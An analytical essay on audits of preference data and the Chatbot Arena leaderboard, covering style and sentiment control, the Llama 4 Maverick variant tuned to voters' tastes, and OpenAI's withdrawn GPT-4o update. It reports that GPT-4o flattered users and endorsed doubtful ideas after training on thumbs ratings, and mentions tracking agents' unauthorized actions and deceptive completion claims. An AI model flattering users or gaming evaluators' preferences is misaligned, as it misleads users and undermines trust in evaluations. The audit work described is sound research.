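z = rescaled value of (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Here f_A and f_B are the counts for the two responses. Dividing by their sum makes a 20-token difference matter less between long answers than between short ones. The ratio is about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

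The four differences enter the Bradley-Terry model as extra terms:

Pr(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ_1·z_1 + γ_2·z_2 + γ_3·z_3 + γ_4·z_4)

The regression estimates the models' scores (s) and the style coefficients (γ) together, and the ranking uses only the scores. LMSYS ran the regression with different sets of features.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
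| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, a response one standard deviation longer than one from an equally strong model has a 56% chance of winning, equivalent to an advantage of about 43 points on Arena's scale. The coefficient for lists falls by almost three quarters once the regression includes length, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

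LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and formatting a distant second, while Movva and colleagues found that formatting raised the predicted win rate by 19 points at equal length. These results conflict less than they seem to because the studies used different methods. LMSYS's regression gives each model its own score, which removes any advantage that formatting seems to have only because strong models use more of it. Prolific's estimate of the reward for sycophancy also shrank once its regression accounted for model strength. Movva and colleagues also left out coding and mathematics, and they measured the effect only on pairs whose formatting differed.

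Style control moved some models a long way. The table shows overall ranks before and after each correction.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

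Some of these moves look larger than they are because models with similar scores shared a rank. Five models tied for 6th in LMSYS's list, so a modest change in score could separate them by several ranks. Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall and rose only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts, although LMSYS wrote that it rose substantially. On hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

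LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis is observational. Longer answers may also be better, for example when a model works through a reasoning problem step by step and is right more often as a result. The length coefficient then includes part of the reward for being right, and the correction takes that part away from models that explain their reasoning. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting, which could separate the effect of length from that of quality.

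This is strong evidence that an audit changed practice, though the same group did the audit and was responsible for the practice. The idea also spread to a competitor, Scale AI, whose leaderboard, launched in September 2025, has its own style control, documented in the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

### Which ranking is the default?

At first the corrected ranking was an optional extra. An April 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, still ordered the models by uncorrected score and gave the style-controlled rank in a second column. Grok-3 ranked first by uncorrected score and third with style control.

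Arena seems to have made style control the default for its text ranking soon afterwards. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company noticed on August 26, 2025 that style had different effects in its search ranking than in ordinary chat, and responded by "defaulting this leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry" while it studied the difference. Arena would have had little reason to announce this unless other rankings already used style control by default. It now offers the uncorrected text ranking as a separate view, which also suggests that the default changed. But Arena doesn't seem to have announced the switch, so its date and the reasons for it are uncertain.

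The search entry is a small example of an audit that led to the removal of a correction. Arena gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how different the effects were.

Arena publishes the history of its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so anyone can check how much the choice of default matters. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* contains the code that computes these rankings. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the votes that Arena released in July 2025, which include length and Markdown counts for each response, so a developer who trains on them could also control for style.

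Without that step, a reward model trained on the votes will still learn to favor length. LMArena found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time in its recent data, so correcting the ranking has probably not changed what voters reward.

### Sentiment control

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended the method to emojis and tone. Its trait annotator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified each model's side of a conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

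Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a model to insult them and prefer the more convincing insult. These win rates are not adjusted for response length or for which models tend to use a positive tone.

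With the new features in the regression, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena repeated its warning that positive tone may accompany better answers, and said it would soon add sentiment control to every leaderboard category.

Sentiment control was published as a finding and promised, but there is little sign that Arena has introduced it. The votes released in July 2025 came with length and Markdown counts for style control, but nothing about emojis or tone. The changelog, which runs from that month to October 2026, has no entry for sentiment control. Arena could have introduced it before the changelog began, but the data format makes that unlikely.

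### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version of Maverick that had scored well on Arena was not the one people could download. In a statement that week, quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was customized for human preference. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, promised to add the downloadable version to the ranking, and said it was updating its policies. TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version entered the ranking in 32nd place, while the experimental version had been second.

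Findeis and colleagues later used their toolkit to compare the two versions. They had a trait annotator mark which version's response showed each trait more, the same way they compare chosen and rejected responses. The experimental version was more verbose and enthusiastic and used more emojis. The toolkit had already shown that Arena's voters reward verbosity, and controlling for sentiment lowered the experimental model's rank, so the customization seems to have been aimed at the voters' tastes.

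This audit came after the public dispute had already led LMArena to act, and nothing suggests that the comparison influenced the rules. LMArena could run a similar check before listing a model, testing both versions on the same prompts and flagging large differences in the traits that voters are known to reward. This would work only if the provider had supplied both versions.

The rule that seems most relevant is in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy of April 30, 2026. A provider that wants a score before public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are the same. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The earlier policy of September 8, 2025 (LMArena, 2025) did not require the two to be identical.

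The written promise applies only to this early-release option, which the 2025 policy did not have. Arena may therefore have added the rule because it wanted to offer early scores, rather than because of the Maverick dispute. Arena linked the dispute only to a general update of its policies.

A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, limits the ranking to models available to the global public. Arena also deleted, without giving a reason, a sentence that had let providers choose a system prompt for the test. A system prompt can easily make a model friendlier or more talkative, so the deletion would remove one way to customize a model's personality.

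### The reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published the same month as the Maverick dispute, criticized Arena's rules for testing models. It argued that a few companies could test many private variants and publish only the best score, that developers of proprietary models received far more data from the site, and that Arena had retired many models without telling their developers. The paper audits Arena's ranking procedure and provides less evidence about which traits voters reward.

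LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, and that the researchers' figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama and Gemma. It also objected that the claimed gain of more than 100 points from private testing came from a simulation with an arbitrary variance, and that the reported 112% gain from training on Arena data was measured on a static benchmark of 500 items, with an AI judge and no human votes.

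LMArena's own estimate was that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about

174 × 2/√3,000 = 6.4 points.

If a company tests 50 equally good variants and keeps the highest scorer, that variant's score will be too high by an average of about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points. New votes would gradually remove this advantage, because it came only from luck.

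New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from style. If the 50 variants differ in how cheerful or verbose they are, the company will pick the one that best suits Arena's voters, and that variant will keep winning with fresh votes. LMArena regards any lasting gain as a real improvement in the model, which is correct by definition for a ranking of what voters prefer. But Maverick is a clear example of a gain that didn't reflect better answers, and style control can only partly correct for this.

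The company said it planned to improve the site after discussions with the researchers behind the paper. It promised to state openly that all providers may test several variants, to mark retired models, and to label some scores as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Its September 2025 policy permits multiple variants and refers to a public list of retired models. According to the changelog, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag on September 18 for every publicly released model it had first tested anonymously. The tag covers more models than the original plan, which applied only when a company tested more than ten at once, but it requires "enough" new votes rather than a set number.

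This meets the test for attribution. The reforms made private testing more visible but did not end it, because providers may still choose which variant to release.

Arena also changed how often it shows each model. In September 2025, a model's chance of appearing rose with its score, which LMArena had defended in its reply as good for users. By April 2026, the chance was typically the same for every public model, with adjustments for new and leading ones. This change would address part of the complaint about unequal data, but Arena did not say the complaint was the reason.

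### Filtering voters and correcting for position

Since July 2025, Arena has also changed which votes count. It limits how many votes it keeps for the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which the user tries to identify the model, which removes fewer than 4%. These filters change the mix of prompts, so they can change a model's score even if users' preferences stay the same.

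On September 17, 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", whose votes it described as arbitrary. This resembles the annotator filtering that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, where dropping inconsistent raters shifted the average toward stricter judgments. Arena did not publish its definition of an anomalous pattern, how many voters it removed or what those voters had rewarded. The filter might also exclude people with unusual but consistent tastes. Computing trait strengths with and without the removed votes would show whether the filter did more than reduce noise.

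Arena's correction of May 12, 2026, is better documented. Since March, Arena had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, in which two randomly drawn models answer the user's next message. It found that users' votes in these battles were biased toward the model on the left and toward models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies.

Arena added a term for each to the Bradley-Terry model for its text, vision, search and document rankings. In the notation above, this presumably gives

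Pr(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + style terms + δ·D + λ·O)

Here D is 1 if the vote comes from one of these converted chats, and δ is the left-hand model's advantage in them. O is 1 if only A's company wrote the earlier replies and −1 if only B's company did, and λ is the size of the advantage this gives. The scores then compare the models as if neither had this advantage.

An earlier sign of the company effect came in July 2025, when LMArena reported that Gemini models' performance declined less later in a conversation if the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. Users may prefer a consistent voice, or models may continue more smoothly from text like their own, but the correction doesn't depend on which explanation is true.

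The change also altered the prompts. Votes from converted chats tend to involve longer and harder requests, with more coding and instruction following. A model's gains in May 2026 may therefore be due to the different questions. Arena acknowledged this and warned that scores would shift as it added votes from previous months.

Arena has also begun to measure things that votes capture poorly. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking for factual accuracy, and in October an index that counts AI agents' unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion, according to its *Product Changelog*. These additions fit the evidence that people reward more than correctness, but Arena doesn't credit any audit for them in its notes.

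AutoEvals, another product from July, ranks models using reward models based on millions of Arena votes. Unless Arena corrected the votes first, those reward models will have learned the preference for length and cheerfulness that style and sentiment control were meant to remove.

The changelog lists no correction like the one Movva and colleagues tried, which reversed votes that had gone against refusals. A company that presents its ranking as a reflection of its users' preferences has good reason to hesitate before reversing their votes.

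### New ways to collect data

Community Alignment is the clearest case of a finding changing how researchers collected labels. Zhang and colleagues cite their finding about independently sampled responses as the reason they asked a model for deliberately different ones when building the dataset. They call this negatively correlated sampling because, for example, a secular first answer makes a secular second answer less likely.

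A short calculation shows why drawing more responses would be a poor substitute. Independent sampling produced at least one response that leaned toward traditional values in 15% of sets of four. If every draw has the same chance p of leaning that way,

1 − (1 − p)^4 = 0.15, so p = 0.04.

Reaching the 60% that Zhang and colleagues achieved would then take about 23 independent responses per prompt, and more if some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer. Annotators would not want to read that many, and a researcher who filtered them first would already be choosing responses for their variety.

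The people who made the finding also made this change, and it applies to one new dataset. If other groups adopted the method for their own data, that would be stronger evidence of an effect on the field.

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the team that built MultiPref, proposes a different change, in which an AI judge labels some pairs and people label the rest. The researchers describe each pair by features such as how similar the responses are, how complex the request is and whether it raises a safety concern. They train reward models on many mixtures of human and AI labels, each using different features to decide which pairs go to people. They then train a second model on the results to predict which mixture will work best.

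The best mixtures of human and AI labels gave better reward models than either kind alone. Human labels were most useful on requests of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns. The researchers chose between existing labels in MultiPref, which already had both kinds for every pair, and simulated the same choice on three other datasets. They did not collect new data this way.

Findeis and colleagues published their trait comparison of MultiPref's experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo a year after the routing work, so the routing can't have been a response to it. The routing also optimizes a different goal, and a mixture that scores well on a reward-model benchmark may still carry over the judge's stronger preference for formal language and bold type. A router could instead send human annotators the pairs on which the judge's known preferences are most likely to decide the outcome,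 but this would need testing.

### The flattering GPT-4o

The best-known change to training came after OpenAI released a GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. In a May 2 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said the update had used a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

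OpenAI's standard evaluations and small user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the model anyway. It promised to add one and to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch.

In August 2025, OpenAI went further in its system card for GPT-5. It described scoring responses for sycophancy on conversations like those in real use and using the score as a reward signal in training. It also linked this change to the earlier episode.

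The evidence came from the public reaction and an internal review, though. OpenAI has not published an analysis of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it did not say that it had filtered or relabeled them. A penalty for flattery counteracts the original reward without removing it, so the outcome depends on the relative weights of the two.

A team could have run a simple audit of the ratings before training on them. Each thumb rates one response rather than a pair, so the strength measure would need adapting. A trait annotator could have marked which responses agree with or praise the user, and the team could then have compared the thumbs-up rate with and without the trait within each topic. A large gap would have been a warning, but it would not have shown how much training on the ratings would change a model, because that depends on everything else in the reward.

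### How much silence shows

No 2026 system card or technical report from a leading developer seems to describe extracting traits from the developer's preference data and then filtering the data by those traits. This is weak evidence that nobody does it, because leading developers publish little about their preference data, which they regard as a commercial advantage. A team that dropped a batch of bad labels would also have no particular reason to announce it.

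How much silence should count depends on how likely the organization would be to report a change. Suppose there is an even chance that a developer has made such a change, and that one that has would publish it only a tenth of the time. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability from 50% to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47%.

If an organization would report a change nine times out of ten, the same silence lowers the probability that it made one to 9%. Arena is closer to this kind of organization because it has logged its changes since July 2025, though its unannounced switch to style control shows that its record has gaps. The absence of sentiment control and refusal corrections from Arena's log is therefore some evidence that it hasn't adopted them, while the absence of trait audits from a closed developer's system card is very little evidence that the developer hasn't run any.

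Open projects are easier to check. OLMo's developers publish the preference data they train on, which allowed Xiao and Aranguri, and Blank and colleagues, to trace faults in the model's behavior to particular parts of the data. If a future release drops the responsible sources or chooses its response writers differently, researchers will be able to see the change in the data. If the release notes also credit the audit, researchers will know that it prompted the change.
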